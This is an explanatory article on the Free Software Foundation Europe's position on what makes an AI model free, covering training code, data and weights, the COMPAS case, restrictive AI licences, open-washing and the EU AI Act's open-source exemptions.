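# The Free Software Foundation Europe on when an AI model is free

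## The FSFE, the four freedoms and the parts of an AI model

The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) is a charity that campaigns for software its users can control. A group of European advocates founded it in 2001. Since about 2020 its volunteers and staff have also written about artificial intelligence, and much of that writing concerns what a developer must release, and on what terms, for an AI system to count as free. Free software is software whose licence lets everyone use, study, share and improve it. "Free" refers to these rights, so a free program may still cost money. The FSFE treats "open source" as another name for free software.

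### The organisation

The FSFE is a registered association with its legal seat in Hamburg, according to its annual accounts, the *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Dezember 2024* (2025). Its *About* page describes its work as explaining free software to people and organisations and removing obstacles to its adoption. It is small, with income of about €1.06 million in 2024, according to its *Income and Expenses 2024* page. About €697,000 of that, roughly two thirds, came from donations, supporters' contributions and membership fees. Paid services brought in €193,000, sponsors €101,000 and NGI Zero, an internet programme with European Union money, €49,000. Policy advocacy of every kind cost €106,000, and AI is a modest part of that work. The annual report, *Software Freedom in Europe 2025*, has a few lines on the EU's AI Act and far more on a court case between Apple and the European Commission in which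 the FSFE has intervened.

Through its campaign "Public Money? Public Code!", the FSFE asks lawmakers to require a free licence for software that public bodies commission with public money. It argues that this would save money, since one administration can reuse what another has paid for, and would help avoid vendor lock-in, where a customer cannot leave a supplier because nobody else may change the software. In a March 2022 news item, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*, the FSFE extended the demand to publicly funded AI.

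The FSFE is easy to confuse with two American organisations. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), founded in 1985, is a separate body. It maintains the Free Software Definition, and its staff discussed their own criteria for AI in *FSF's criteria for free machine learning applications* (2025), a talk at the FOSDEM conference in Brussels. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the Open Source Definition, approves licences, and released a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Statements by either organisation are not evidence of the FSFE's views, but the FSFE does rely on both to check licences. In *SFP#40*, a 2025 episode of the FSFE's Software Freedom Podcast, Johannes Näder, who runs "Public Money? Public Code!", told listeners to look a licence up in the lists of the FSF, the OSI or Debian, a community that builds a free operating system.

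### Four freedoms and one source code

Vincent Lequertier, an FSFE volunteer who researched AI for healthcare at a university in Lyon, set out the four freedoms in the FSFE's *Controlling technology at the age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article under his own name. Sander and Ceballos (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Free Software*, the FSFE's policy paper, gave the same list almost word for word. Every user has the freedom:

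- "to use software for any purpose, without geographical limitations", so a licence that bars commercial use, for example, is not a free one;
- "to study software, without any non-disclosure agreement", which means that users may also tell others what they find;
- "to share software and copy it at no cost", with a neighbour or with the whole world;
- "to improve software and share the improvements", so that one person's repair can reach everybody else.

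A licence has to grant all four freedoms. Permission and a working copy are enough to use and share a program, but people need more material to study and improve it.

Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, and a compiler translates it into the instructions a processor carries out. Most users receive only the translated program. Suppose a payroll program rounds every payment down to a whole euro. In the source code, a programmer can find the line that does the rounding, guess from the names around it what the author intended, change it and compile again. In the translated program, the same rule is a few bytes among millions, without names or comments. The user can still run and copy the program, but can make very little use of a right to improve it.

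Licence writers therefore speak of the preferred form for modification, the form of a work that a developer would choose in order to change it. For ordinary programs this seldom causes much argument. A post on the OSI's forum, *Open Source to require documentation for the first time for AI?*, offers a simple test of completeness, which is whether the source code produces the software. Code without comments can pass, as can code in assembly language, the notation closest to machine instructions, provided the author wrote it that way.

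AI makes this arrangement harder to maintain. According to the Linux news site LWN, Richard Fontana, a lawyer who works on open-source licensing, has argued that both the FSF's four freedoms and the OSI's definition belong to an earlier technological era.

### How a model comes about

A machine-learning system learns its decisive rules from data instead of having programmers write them. Developers collect training data, such as emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and write training code. This code prepares the data and then trains the model by repeatedly feeding examples through it, comparing the output with the wanted answer, and adjusting the model's numbers, called weights, to reduce the error slightly. When training stops, the developers save the weights to a file. Another program, called inference code, loads the file and applies the weights to new input.

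In an interview published by the FSFE (2021), Lequertier, who used to mix sound at a local radio station, compared an AI model to a mixing desk. Microphones and music go in and a broadcast comes out, with countless knobs and sliders in between. Training adjusts the knobs automatically until the output meets a definition of success that someone chose beforehand. Someone who takes over the desk with its settings intact can reproduce the sound, but has no record of why the knobs were set that way.

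Of these parts, the training code and data together come closest to source code, if source code means the material that produces the software. The training code resembles ordinary source code in that people write it and can read it, but it leaves much of the model's behaviour open. The same training code can produce a spam filter from one set of emails and a sorter of customer complaints from another. The data determine a good part of that behaviour but do nothing without code. The weights determine what the model computes, but no person wrote them, and reading them explains little. The inference code is often generic, and many different models can run on the same copy. Even with the same training code and data, a second run usually gives slightly different weights, because training involves random choices, and training a large model costs vastly more than compiling a program.

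In *Training data access*, a contributor to the OSI's forum rejects the comparison with compiled programs. The contributor argues that a trained model is nothing like binary code because its mathematical operations are exact and stay the same whether or not anyone knows the training data. The operations are exact, but so are a compiled program's instructions, which the processor's manual defines, so exactness does not distinguish the two. A stronger argument for the objection is that developers routinely change models by training the existing weights further, whereas few people improve an ordinary program by editing the compiled version.

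### What the weights of a spam filter allow

A very small spam filter could start each email at −1.0, add a weight for each word on its list, and mark the message as spam if the total is above zero. If training gives "winner" a weight of +2.1, "invoice" +1.4 and "meeting" −1.8, a message that reads "Invoice for March" scores −1.0 + 1.4 = +0.4 and is marked as spam. If the invoice is genuine, this is a false positive, a term that Lequertier also explained with spam in the FSFE's 2020 podcast episode (*Transcript of SFP#7 Artificial intelligence as Free Software with Vincent Lequertier*).

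A bookkeeper who has the weights, the list of words they belong to and a few lines of code to add them up can run the filter on her own mail and, if the licence allows it, copy it for a colleague. She can count its mistakes. She can also see that the weight for "invoice" caused the filter to block a message, and cut that weight to +0.3, which lowers the message's score to −0.7 and lets it through. She could also label a few hundred of her own emails and train the filter further on those.

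She cannot find out why "invoice" stood at +1.4. Perhaps the developers used mail from people who never receive real invoices, or perhaps someone mislabelled a batch of real ones. She cannot tell which from the number, and if there was a bad batch, she cannot remove it and retrain the filter. Her correction may also have removed a useful defence against fake invoices, and she won't know unless she finds some to test the filter on. She can measure whether the filter does badly on Portuguese mail, but she cannot tell whether the developers left Portuguese out or labelled it carelessly.

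With a large language model, users mostly lose even the ability to correct it by hand, because it has billions of weights and any one word acts through a great many of them. Further training is still a powerful way to change a model of this size. In the podcast, Lequertier gave the example of a model that had won an image-recognition contest. A user with a home computer can retrain part of it to tell cats from dogs, which is much faster than training a new model from scratch. Weights under a free licence, with code to run them, therefore give users the freedom to use and share a model, much of the freedom to improve it, and rather little of the freedom to study it.

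### What the FSFE has published on AI

The FSFE's texts on AI differ in who wrote them and on whose behalf, and a volunteer's article carries less weight than a demand the charity puts to legislators. The texts are listed below in order of date.

- 2020: the podcast episode with Lequertier. The FSFE's president, Matthias Kirschner, was one of the hosts, but the views are the guest's. To understand an AI, Lequertier said, one needs its training data (or at least their characteristics, if the data are too sensitive to share), its training code and a way to evaluate it.

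- 2020 or 2021, most likely: Lequertier's signed article. It carries no date. Its newest references are from 2020, it treats European legislation on AI as still to come, and the policy paper of March 2022 shares whole passages with it. This is the text with the explicit condition that both training code and training data be free. The FSFE publishes it on its own site, under a volunteer's name.

- December 2021: the interview with the mixing desk, part of a series for the FSFE's twentieth birthday. Lequertier was by then a member of the FSFE's General Assembly, which gives him some standing in the organisation, but he was again answering for himself. He said that AI models should be published and freely accessible.

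- March 2022: the policy paper by Alexander Sander and Lina Ceballos, both on the FSFE's staff. This is an institutional position. It bears the charity's name and puts demands to the legislators who were then working on the AI Act. Sander and Ceballos want public authorities and public research institutions to publish the AI systems they use, with a description, a version history and the source code. They do not ask for free training data or for weights.

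- May and June 2023: news items on safeguards for free software in the AI Act, which appear in the FSFE's *List of pages tagged "AI"*. These too are institutional, but they concern the treatment of free software under the law.

- April 2024: *Free Software and AI openness* (2024), a paper on licences. It came out of ZOOOM, a project with European Commission funding in which the FSFE was a partner, and Singhal (2024), an FSFE project manager, covered similar ground in a talk at FOSDEM that year. A project paper is not automatically policy. In this case the FSFE (2024) presented the three recommendations as its own in a news item that December, which brings the paper close to an institutional position on licensing terms.

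- July 2025: the FSFE's *SFP#36*, a podcast episode in which Sander defended the AI Act against companies that wanted to delay it. He also recalled the FSFE's work on the Act's exemption for free software. These are remarks by a member of staff on a policy he handles, and they do not touch on which parts of a model must be free.

- 2025: the podcast episode with Näder on open-washing, the practice of passing proprietary software off as free. He gave the definition as the FSFE's. His further judgement, that a name such as OpenAI is already a case of it, he marked as a personal opinion.

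The most demanding claim, that training data must be free, therefore rests on a volunteer's article. The staff paper shares much of the article's language but omits this sentence, and Sander and Ceballos don't explain why.

In 2026 the FSFE's work on AI has dealt with other matters. The FSFE's *News* page lists a licensing workshop with many discussions of language models, criticism of England's National Health Service for withdrawing public code, reportedly out of fear that AI systems would scan it for weaknesses, and a call for the right to uninstall AI features from Android devices. The most substantial text, *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (August 2026), examines whether developers can put a free licence on code that a language model wrote. A licence needs a copyright holder, and most jurisdictions recognise only humans as authors. Purely generated code therefore falls into the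 public domain, and nobody can attach terms to it, including copyleft terms, which oblige people who pass software on to keep it free. Code with enough human creative work can still qualify for copyright, so the FSFE advises developers to disclose their use of AI tools and document what they did themselves.

That article is about what models produce. It does not address whether anyone holds copyright in the weights, although no person writes those either and licensing them raises the same question. As of 2 December 2026, the FSFE news page shows no newer statement on what makes a model itself free.

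## The FSFE's test: free training code and free training data

Lequertier's condition for a free AI system takes up one sentence of his FSFE article. Its reasoning has three steps:

1. Software is free only if every user may improve it and share the improvements.
2. An AI application "requires its training code and training data" if people are to modify it freely.
3. An AI application is therefore free only if both carry a free software licence.

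The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. People modify models without the training code or the training data by training the weights further, and Lequertier recommends this in the same article for managing public infrastructure. So step 2 is false if "modify" covers any useful change, but it holds if the word means the changes the developer could make, such as removing a batch of mislabelled emails and training again from the start. Source code lets users of ordinary software make the same changes as its author, and the word "freely" suggests that Lequertier meant something similar for models, though he doesn't say so explicitly.

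Step 3 requires a licence for the data, so offering them for download is not enough. Someone who may read the data but not redistribute them cannot pass on a corrected version, and so lacks the freedom to share improvements.

### Weights as an extra

Lequertier concedes that people may struggle to use their freedoms even when the code and data are free, because training a large model takes expertise and a lot of computing power. He writes that releasing the trained model as free software "would greatly improve accessibility" in those cases, but he does not require it for a model to count as free.

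An ordinary program is still free if its author publishes only the source code, since anybody can compile it. The same reasoning applies to an AI model only to the extent that people can afford to train it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute. Training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. That figure assumes the recipe is already known and isn't substantially changed. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, describes a model with 275 million weights whose main training phase takes about a day on one machine with eight processors. A university department could manage that, so a small system released without weights can be free in practice. With the larger model,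 a company or a national research programme could make use of the freedom, but the bookkeeper with her spam would have it in name only.

Even someone who can afford to retrain a model will rarely get the same weights, so examining the model that a bank or ministry actually uses requires its original weights. A developer could pass Lequertier's test without releasing them, which would leave the public unable to check the model's decisions. Adding weights as a third condition would close this gap, and the article contains no argument against it.

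### Accessibility, transparency and fairness

One of the article's three reasons for making AI free is accessibility, by which Lequertier means that everyone can reuse a system for their own purposes. Developers then avoid repeating one another's work, nobody pays licence fees, and more people can take part. Much of this argument concerns finished models, which are what most people reuse.

Lequertier divides transparency into openness, the right to be informed about the software, and interpretability, the ability to identify which factors led to a prediction and how much each one counted. He names two free tools for interpretability. LIME imitates a complicated model with a simpler one that people can read, though the simpler model explains the original only as far as the two agree. Captum estimates how much each input and parameter contributed to a result. Both tools work on a trained model,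 and neither requires the full training data. He also acknowledges that a proprietary model can be transparent, and that a model with millions or billions of parameters is hard to read even when it is free.

Ettinger and colleagues report that researchers can trace Olmo 3's chains of reasoning back to the original training data. Researchers can't do this with the weights alone, so it is impossible when a developer keeps the data secret.

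The FSFE article distinguishes two measures of fairness. One compares groups, for instance by false positive rates, and the other checks whether similar individuals get similar results. Lequertier notes that satisfying both may be impossible. He argues that free release makes discrimination easier to find and correct, but calls it necessary but not sufficient, since a free system can still be unfair.

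### What openness would have added to COMPAS

His main example of unfairness is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant in the United States is to reoffend. He writes that for African Americans "44.9% of cases were false positives". The figure comes from the American newsroom ProPublica and covers only defendants who did not reoffend. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 1,795 of the Black defendants in its sample did not reoffend within two years, and COMPAS had rated 805 of them, or 44.85%, as medium or high risk. Those 805 are about 22% of all the Black defendants in the sample. Among white defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 23.45% as medium or high risk.

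The reporters found this without the program's code, its formula or the data behind it. They used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people from a Florida sheriff's office, matched them with court records by name and date of birth, and counted the errors among the 7,214 defendants they could follow for two years. This counts against the claim that free release is necessary, because outputs and outcomes were enough to detect the disparity, although ProPublica needed Florida's strong open-records laws to get them.

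Explaining the disparity was much harder. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, gave ProPublica the basics of its formula but kept the calculations secret. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of it from the Florida records. Their results suggest that the score does not vary with age in a straight line, contrary to the company's documentation. If so, they argue, ProPublica's analysis does not support its further finding that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score even after adjustment for age, prior crimes and other factors. They could not confirm their reconstruction because they lacked many of the answers that go into the score, including all 22 on work, education and drug use. They also found people with long criminal records and low scores, but could not tell whether these came from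 typing errors, faulty calculations or the intended design.

Anyone with the formula and a defendant's answers could settle such questions by recalculating the score. The equivalent for a machine-learning system is the weights and the inference code, which the test leaves out. Training code and data would instead help people find out why the formula has its weights and whether the people whose data it was built on resemble those it now scores. COMPAS is an imperfect example of machine learning, since Rudin and colleagues describe it as the product of years of sociological study.

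Full disclosure would not have ended the argument over fairness. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so by that measure the score was about equally fair to both groups. Rudin and colleagues also found that a fully open model using only age was just as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. This finding supports Lequertier's point that openness is "not sufficient" for fairness.

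Open data did help others check the journalists' work. ProPublica published its dataset, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a processing error in it that had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error had little effect on the false positive rates.

### Data too sensitive to publish

When training data cannot be released under any licence, the FSFE article suggests publishing its statistical properties. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict how long patients will stay. It releases the training code and, in place of the records, a table showing the number of patients and their average stay, grouped by age, sex and diagnosis. An outsider who sees that the hospital had almost no patients under 18 will distrust the model's predictions for children. But she cannot correct a faulty record and retrain the model. She could train on invented patients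 that fit the table, but their records would lack any connections between symptoms, treatment and recovery that the table leaves out.

Lequertier has faced this difficulty in his own research. In his 2021 interview with the FSFE, he said that access to individual health data is often restricted and that an ethics committee must approve each study. He also said that data without enough detail can weaken a model, especially one that makes predictions about individuals.

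The hospital's system therefore fails the test as he wrote it, since step 2 requires the data and a summary of them does not allow the same modifications. His suggestion appears in the discussion of transparency, where it makes sense because the hospital has been as open as it can be about a system that is still not free. One could also read it as an exception to the test, much as the OSI's definition accepts a detailed description in place of data that cannot be shared, but the article has no rule for deciding which data are sensitive enough. The strict reading is more coherent. Its drawback is that many medical models can never be free, however well their developers behave, although a hospital may still use such a model and put a free licence on its code and weights.

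### What the FSFE asks of public bodies

In their March 2022 policy paper, Sander and Ceballos avoid this problem by asking for less. They write that public bodies should enter source code and descriptions in a public register. Beyond that, they ask only that information about the data and how the AI processed them "should be made available". The hospital could supply information about the data.

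The policy paper's only licensing rule that involves data is the reverse of Lequertier's. It says that if an AI system uses open data, its code must be free. A smaller difference is that Lequertier wrote that with free software everyone can run the AI "and look up the data that went through it", while the matching sentence in the policy paper mentions only running and testing it. In the conference slides *Free Software and AI in Europe*, Sander (2023) again called for AI that is transparent, fair, accessible and free software, with no condition on training data. A city could therefore meet all these demands with a system that fails Lequertier's test because its training data isn't free.

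A Spanish case has since given the demand for source code some legal support. The case concerned BOSCO, a government program that decides who gets a discount on their electricity bill. Civio, a non-profit in Madrid, began to suspect errors after complaints from rejected applicants, including a widowed pensioner who was entitled to the discount even if her income was above the limit. The ministry refused to hand over the source code, citing intellectual property and public security. The Supreme Court ordered access in September 2025, after seven years of appeals and denials, according to Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025). It held that copyright and security do not automatically justify secrecy and must be weighed against the public interest. It added that outside scrutiny can improve security by exposing flaws.

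In *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (February 2026), the FSFE welcomed the ruling as support for the freedom to study. It also noted that the precedent holds only in Spain, and that an FSFE volunteer in the Netherlands had gone to court for the code of a parliamentary app and lost. Access to code is only one of the four freedoms, and a court order to disclose a program gives nobody a licence to change or share it. Despite winning, Civio still did not have the code at the end of 2025.

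The ruling may apply only partly to AI. BOSCO's task was to apply conditions set by regulations, and a misapplied condition should be visible in the source code of such a program, but usually not in that of a learned system. The judges also gave weight to the absence of applicants' personal data from BOSCO's source code, whereas the training data for a benefits system that learned from past cases would contain a lot of it. The court's reasoning is therefore a good argument for opening the training code but a much weaker one for opening the data.

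### Four releases under the test

The table independently applies Lequertier's test to four language models. The FSFE has not issued these verdicts. Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

| Release | Training data | Licences | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Not in the release | Modified MIT licence on the weights | Fails |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion tokens, undisclosed | Apache 2.0 on the weights | Fails |
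| Olmo 3 32B | About 6 trillion tokens, public | Apache 2.0 on code and weights, ODC-By on the data collection | Code passes, data fail on a strict reading |
| Comma v0.1 | 1 or 2 trillion tokens, public | Open licence or public domain for each text | Passes, with some doubt about individual texts |

Mistral, a French company, published the weights of Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, on 29 October 2026. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the licence is free of charge until the user sells hosting of the model. That clause alone would make the licence non-free, but the release would fail the FSFE's test under any licence, because it contains neither training data nor training code.

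The result is the same for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, even though the licence on its weights permits any use, because the test does not mention weights. Mistral also uses Apache 2.0 for some models, such as Clipstral, a small search model listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* news. Most releases do not include full training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the OSI's definition requires.

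Olmo 3 is the hard case. Ai2 has published the training code, the data and the intermediate versions of the model, so anyone with the money can repeat or alter the whole process. But much of the text comes from the web, where most pages are under copyright. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, explain that the licence of an earlier Ai2 dataset, Dolma, covers the collection but not the individual documents, whose authors keep their rights. The licence is ODC-By. The missing permission has practical consequences, because rights holders have already forced the takedown of other datasets, including the Pile. A more lenient reader could still say that Olmo's users have everything they need to modify the model, which was the point of step 2. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss release with Apache-licensed weights and code, raises the same question, because its datasets are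 all public but may still contain text that nobody has freely licensed.

Kandpal and colleagues tried to avoid this problem. Their Common Pile is eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, public-domain books, government documents and free software. They accepted only public-domain works and licences that let anyone use, modify and share the text for any purpose, which comes close to the four freedoms. They excluded texts that bar commercial use, and text written by language models, because its legal status is unsettled. They trained the two Comma models, each with 7 billion parameters, on a filtered selection of the Common Pile, and released the selection, the models and the code that prepared the data. They used lingua, a publicly available framework, for the training and listed their settings. Some documents may still be wrongly licensed, because people repost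 copyrighted work under licences they had no right to grant, and the team does not claim to have caught every case.

So a language model can pass the FSFE's test. Comma 1T beat older models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks, even though those models were trained on unlicensed text. The constraint is the supply of free text, and Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources as many as 16 times to reach 2 trillion training tokens. Qwen3 8B, trained on 18 times as many tokens, did better on most benchmarks, but the researchers consider that comparison unreliable because the training budgets are so different.

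## Use restrictions and open-washing

Many developers of AI models set narrower terms than the makers of the Common Pile. They let people download, change and share the weights, but forbid certain uses, such as surveillance or medical advice. The FSFE's *Free Software and AI openness* objects to such clauses, and Niharika Singhal had made the same case in her FOSDEM talk. Much of the detail is in a longer report from the same ZOOOM project, *Licensing Framework for Choosing the Degree of Openness of a Process, Product or Service* (Emanuilov, Suksi and colleagues, 2023), which three FSFE staff wrote with several universities and a research institute.

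### What the licences forbid

In *Codes Bound by Ethics*, Singhal sorts the restrictions into five kinds: field of endeavour, behaviour, community management, commercial practice and "ethical" incompatibility. The kinds overlap, and one licence can contain several.

Meta's licences for its Llama language models are an example of commercial restrictions. Meta released the first model in 2023 for research only. Its licence for Llama 2, later that year, permits commercial use, but any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for separate permission. Very few companies are that large, but the four freedoms belong to every user, so this clause alone makes the licence non-free. An attached policy also prohibits military use, among other things.

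The Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which a group of AI researchers and lawyers launched in 2019, focus on restricting users' behaviour. Each licence has an appendix of prohibited uses, and each community of developers can choose its own list. One such licence, the CodeML Open RAIL-M, forbids using the model "for fully automated decision making that adversely impacts an individual's legal rights" or to generate personal information "that can be used to harm an individual". BLOOM, a large language model that more than 1,000 volunteer researchers built with French public funding, has a RAIL that excludes law enforcement and healthcare, according to Emanuilov and colleagues. They consider this case worse because taxpayers have paid for a model that some of them are not allowed to use.

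### The harms the FSFE sees

Singhal argues that these licences contradict the definitions of both free software and open source, and names four practical harms: barriers to use and reuse, obstacles to adaptation, less control over technology, and weaker oversight and transparency. Emanuilov and colleagues try to explain how such harms arise, using headings from an essay by Richard Stallman, the founder of the FSF.

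Vague wording is one cause. Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, came with a RAIL that bars using it to give medical advice or interpret medical results. Emanuilov and colleagues say that this keeps people from generating medical images that could improve care. The ban may not cover such images, since an invented X-ray for training a diagnostic program is neither advice nor an interpretation. But a hospital would need a lawyer to confirm that, and might well pick another model instead.

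They also say that users cannot adapt or fix a restricted model, which goes too far, because RAILs permit changes. Their evidence supports the narrower complaint that some RAILs let rights shrink as a model is passed on. Under an ordinary free licence, everyone who receives a copy gets their rights directly from the original author. Under these RAILs, people get their rights from whoever gave them the copy, and that person may add further terms as long as the use restrictions stay in place, so the tenth person in the chain can end up with far fewer rights than the first. Their example of a model nobody can build on, the first LLaMA, is weaker still, because they name three chatbots that developers built on it: Alpaca, Vicuna and OpenAssistant. The licence did keep those projects out of commercial use.

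The claim about oversight needs an example, and the FSFE doesn't give one. Language models sometimes memorise home addresses and phone numbers from their training data. A privacy researcher measuring how often this happens has to prompt the model until it produces some. On a literal reading, the CodeML clause on personal information forbids her experiment, even though she is trying to protect the people concerned.

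### When two licences collide

Incompatibility is easiest to see with copyleft. Suppose a volunteer merges a translation program under the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft licence, with a speech-recognition component whose source code is under a RAIL. She wants to give the combined program to a refugee charity.

1. The GPL requires her to license the whole program under the GPL, and forbids her to add restrictions of her own.
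2. The RAIL requires her to pass on its list of prohibited uses to everyone who receives the component, including as part of something larger.
3. If she includes the list, she breaches the GPL. If she leaves it out, she breaches the RAIL.

She can run the program on her own computer, but she can't lawfully give it to the charity unless the copyright holders of one component grant her an exception. Keeping the parts separate may help, for instance if a GPL program merely loads a file of weights with its own licence.

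Emanuilov and colleagues mention a different conflict, between two models whose RAILs contain different obligations. Often a developer could still merge the models by passing on both sets of restrictions, such as one license's ban on medical advice and the other's ban on law enforcement. But the bans accumulate, and after several mergers a user has to check every purpose against many lists, written by different authors with different ideas of harm.

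*Free Software and AI openness* makes three recommendations in response to these problems. Two of them deal with licence terms. Developers should safeguard the four freedoms in AI, and they should keep AI licences compatible with free software licences and avoid inventing new ones. The third is for projects that aim to make AI more open and easier to audit to involve civil society.

### Law or licence

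Supporters of use restrictions see them as a way to share a model without giving up responsibility for it. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), licences with these restrictions let developers release their work while specifying limits on its use, "thus promoting transparency and accountability". Supporters also call the licences "open", because people may reuse, adapt, share and sell the work for any purpose the licence does not prohibit. Another argument for the restrictions is that developers often know best where a model fails. A team that has seen its language model invent drug doses has good reason to prohibit its use in hospitals, and can do so in the licence from the day of release.

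The FSFE says legislators should forbid harmful uses. Singhal says checks on ethical compliance "must fall within the purview of regulations and not software licenses". Ethical views differ between countries, and no electorate has authorised licence writers to settle those differences for everyone else. Emanuilov and colleagues add that a licence cannot replace law enforcement. Instead of restrictions, they recommend free tools that help developers find bias, explain a model's results or defend it against attacks. These tools help developers who want a fair and secure model, but they do not stop deliberate misuse.

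The FSFE's reply is convincing where a law already exists. The CodeML ban on automated decisions resembles Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, but lacks its exceptions. The regulation allows some automated decisions if, for example, national law authorises them and provides safeguards. A benefits office could therefore follow the law and still breach the licence.

The reply "leave it to the law" is weaker where legislation takes years or does not cover a use. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Most of its provisions were due to apply from August 2026, but Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, reports that an amendment has moved these deadlines to 2027 and 2028. The Act does not cover purely military AI.

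During such a gap, a licence protects people only if someone can enforce it, and there is little sign that anyone does. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* supports behavioural use clauses but argues that developers lack the means to track whether users obey them. According to the blog post *Behavioural use licensing won’t fix the negative impacts of AI* (2022), early advocates of these licences conceded problems with enforcement, incompatibility and the growing number of licences. Its author supports standard terms for restrictive licences but thinks that "we need so much more than licenses".

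It is also unclear who could sue. In *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a lawyer imagines that BigScience, the project behind BLOOM, releases a model, another company improves it, and a third party misuses the improved version. By default, only the owner of the intellectual property can sue for infringement, and that could be either BigScience or the company, depending on the details. The victims of the misuse would have to persuade a court that the licence was meant to benefit them. Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that bought Vizio televisions, has tried a similar argument against the manufacturer to obtain source code under the GPL. If weights do not qualify for copyright, a licensor may have no claim against someone who got a copy without agreeing to a contract.

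A use restriction can work without a lawsuit, since a cautious company's lawyers may veto a forbidden use. But such companies least need restraining, and a licence appendix won't deter a fraudster who wants to impersonate people. The burdens the FSFE describes therefore fall mainly on people who respect licences, while the protection against everyone else is doubtful. This is a better argument for the FSFE's position than its appeal to legislation, because it holds even where no law exists.

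The US FSF also opposes RAILs. In an April 2026 statement quoted by Slashdot, it argued that use restrictions do not stop licensors from exercising power over users, and recommended strong copyleft and organisations with the resources to enforce it.

### What counts as open-washing

Many developers who restrict use still call their models open. The FSFE calls this open-washing and based its definition on a survey of its community. Näder (2024) invited contributions on the FSFE's public discussion list that May, asking how people would define the practice, whether they knew of companies that had won public tenders through it, and what they would do about it. People could answer on the list, privately or through an anonymous form. Näder later said that almost everyone who took part agreed on what open-washing is. People who follow an FSFE mailing list are likely to share its view of free software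 already, so their agreement is little evidence of how buyers or companies understand the word "open".

The definition has two conditions, which Näder explains in the FSFE's *How to tackle Openwashing?*. The product must be proprietary, meaning that it is not free software or not completely so. And the supplier must create "the misleading impression that it is Free Software". He lists several tactics:

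- names and advertising full of the word "open";
- a quiet licence change, such as a new condition that allows only private use;
- a new licence that sounds free but isn't on the recognised lists;
- a free program that depends on a proprietary server, for which he cites the messaging app Telegram;
- presenting code as open source when people may read it but not change or share it;
- a free basic edition that distracts from the proprietary add-ons customers actually need.

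Supplying proprietary software is not open-washing if the supplier says clearly that it is proprietary, even if it is a version of a free program. A company that sells other people's free software and gives nothing back isn't open-washing either, though Näder dislikes the practice. These exclusions are sensible because they limit the charge to deception.

His one prominent AI example is the name OpenAI. ChatGPT clearly meets the first condition, but it is more doubtful that a name alone meets the second. Emanuilov and colleagues describe the company's history as a "rights ratchet", in which a firm attracts people with openness and then gradually withdraws it. A name that was once fair can become misleading in this way. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with open ideals, offered GPT-3 only through a controlled interface, and cited security and competition when it withheld details of GPT-4.

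The FSFE has mostly left others to apply the definition of open-washing to particular models. Llama 2 is a simple case, since Meta has promoted its Llama models as open source and the Llama 2 licence is clearly not free. A model such as Qwen3 8B, with freely licensed weights and undisclosed data, is much harder, because the definition depends on first deciding what makes a model free. By Lequertier's test it isn't free, so calling it open source is open-washing, but the description is accurate if a free licence on the weights is enough.

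### Dataport and dPhoenixSuite

Näder's best example of successful pressure comes from outside AI. Dataport, an IT provider owned by several German states, offered public administrations a set of office tools called dPhoenixSuite. It had developed the suite with taxpayers' money, built it partly from free programs such as Nextcloud and Jitsi, and advertised it as open source and good for digital sovereignty. Dataport's website linked to the code of some original components, but that code was not enough to install the whole suite.

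The FSFE asked Dataport several times for the complete code of dPhoenixSuite but received only a login to the product. In private, Dataport seemed to accept that there was a problem and promised a later release. The FSFE and others then criticised Dataport publicly and kept following up. Meanwhile ZenDiS, the German government's centre for digital sovereignty, released a similar suite that really was free software. Dataport has since dropped dPhoenixSuite from its range.

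Näder counts this as a success, though he would have preferred Dataport to publish the code. The withdrawal gave users no new freedom. A free competitor arrived at the same time, so it's hard to say how much the criticism achieved. Campaigners against open-washed AI models would usually lack such a competitor. Dataport was also unusually exposed to criticism because it had public owners and customers.

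Publicity is the main way to fight open-washing, because the practice is rarely illegal. Näder says people mostly cannot sue over it and no central office takes complaints. He advises public bodies to write tender criteria that exclude open-washers, and to ask whether they could still switch suppliers later.

### The label under the AI Act

The label also has legal value for AI in the EU. The AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems, or fall under its articles on prohibited practices or transparency. A separate exemption covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The table lists their providers' duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

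| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers from outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy on copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
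| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

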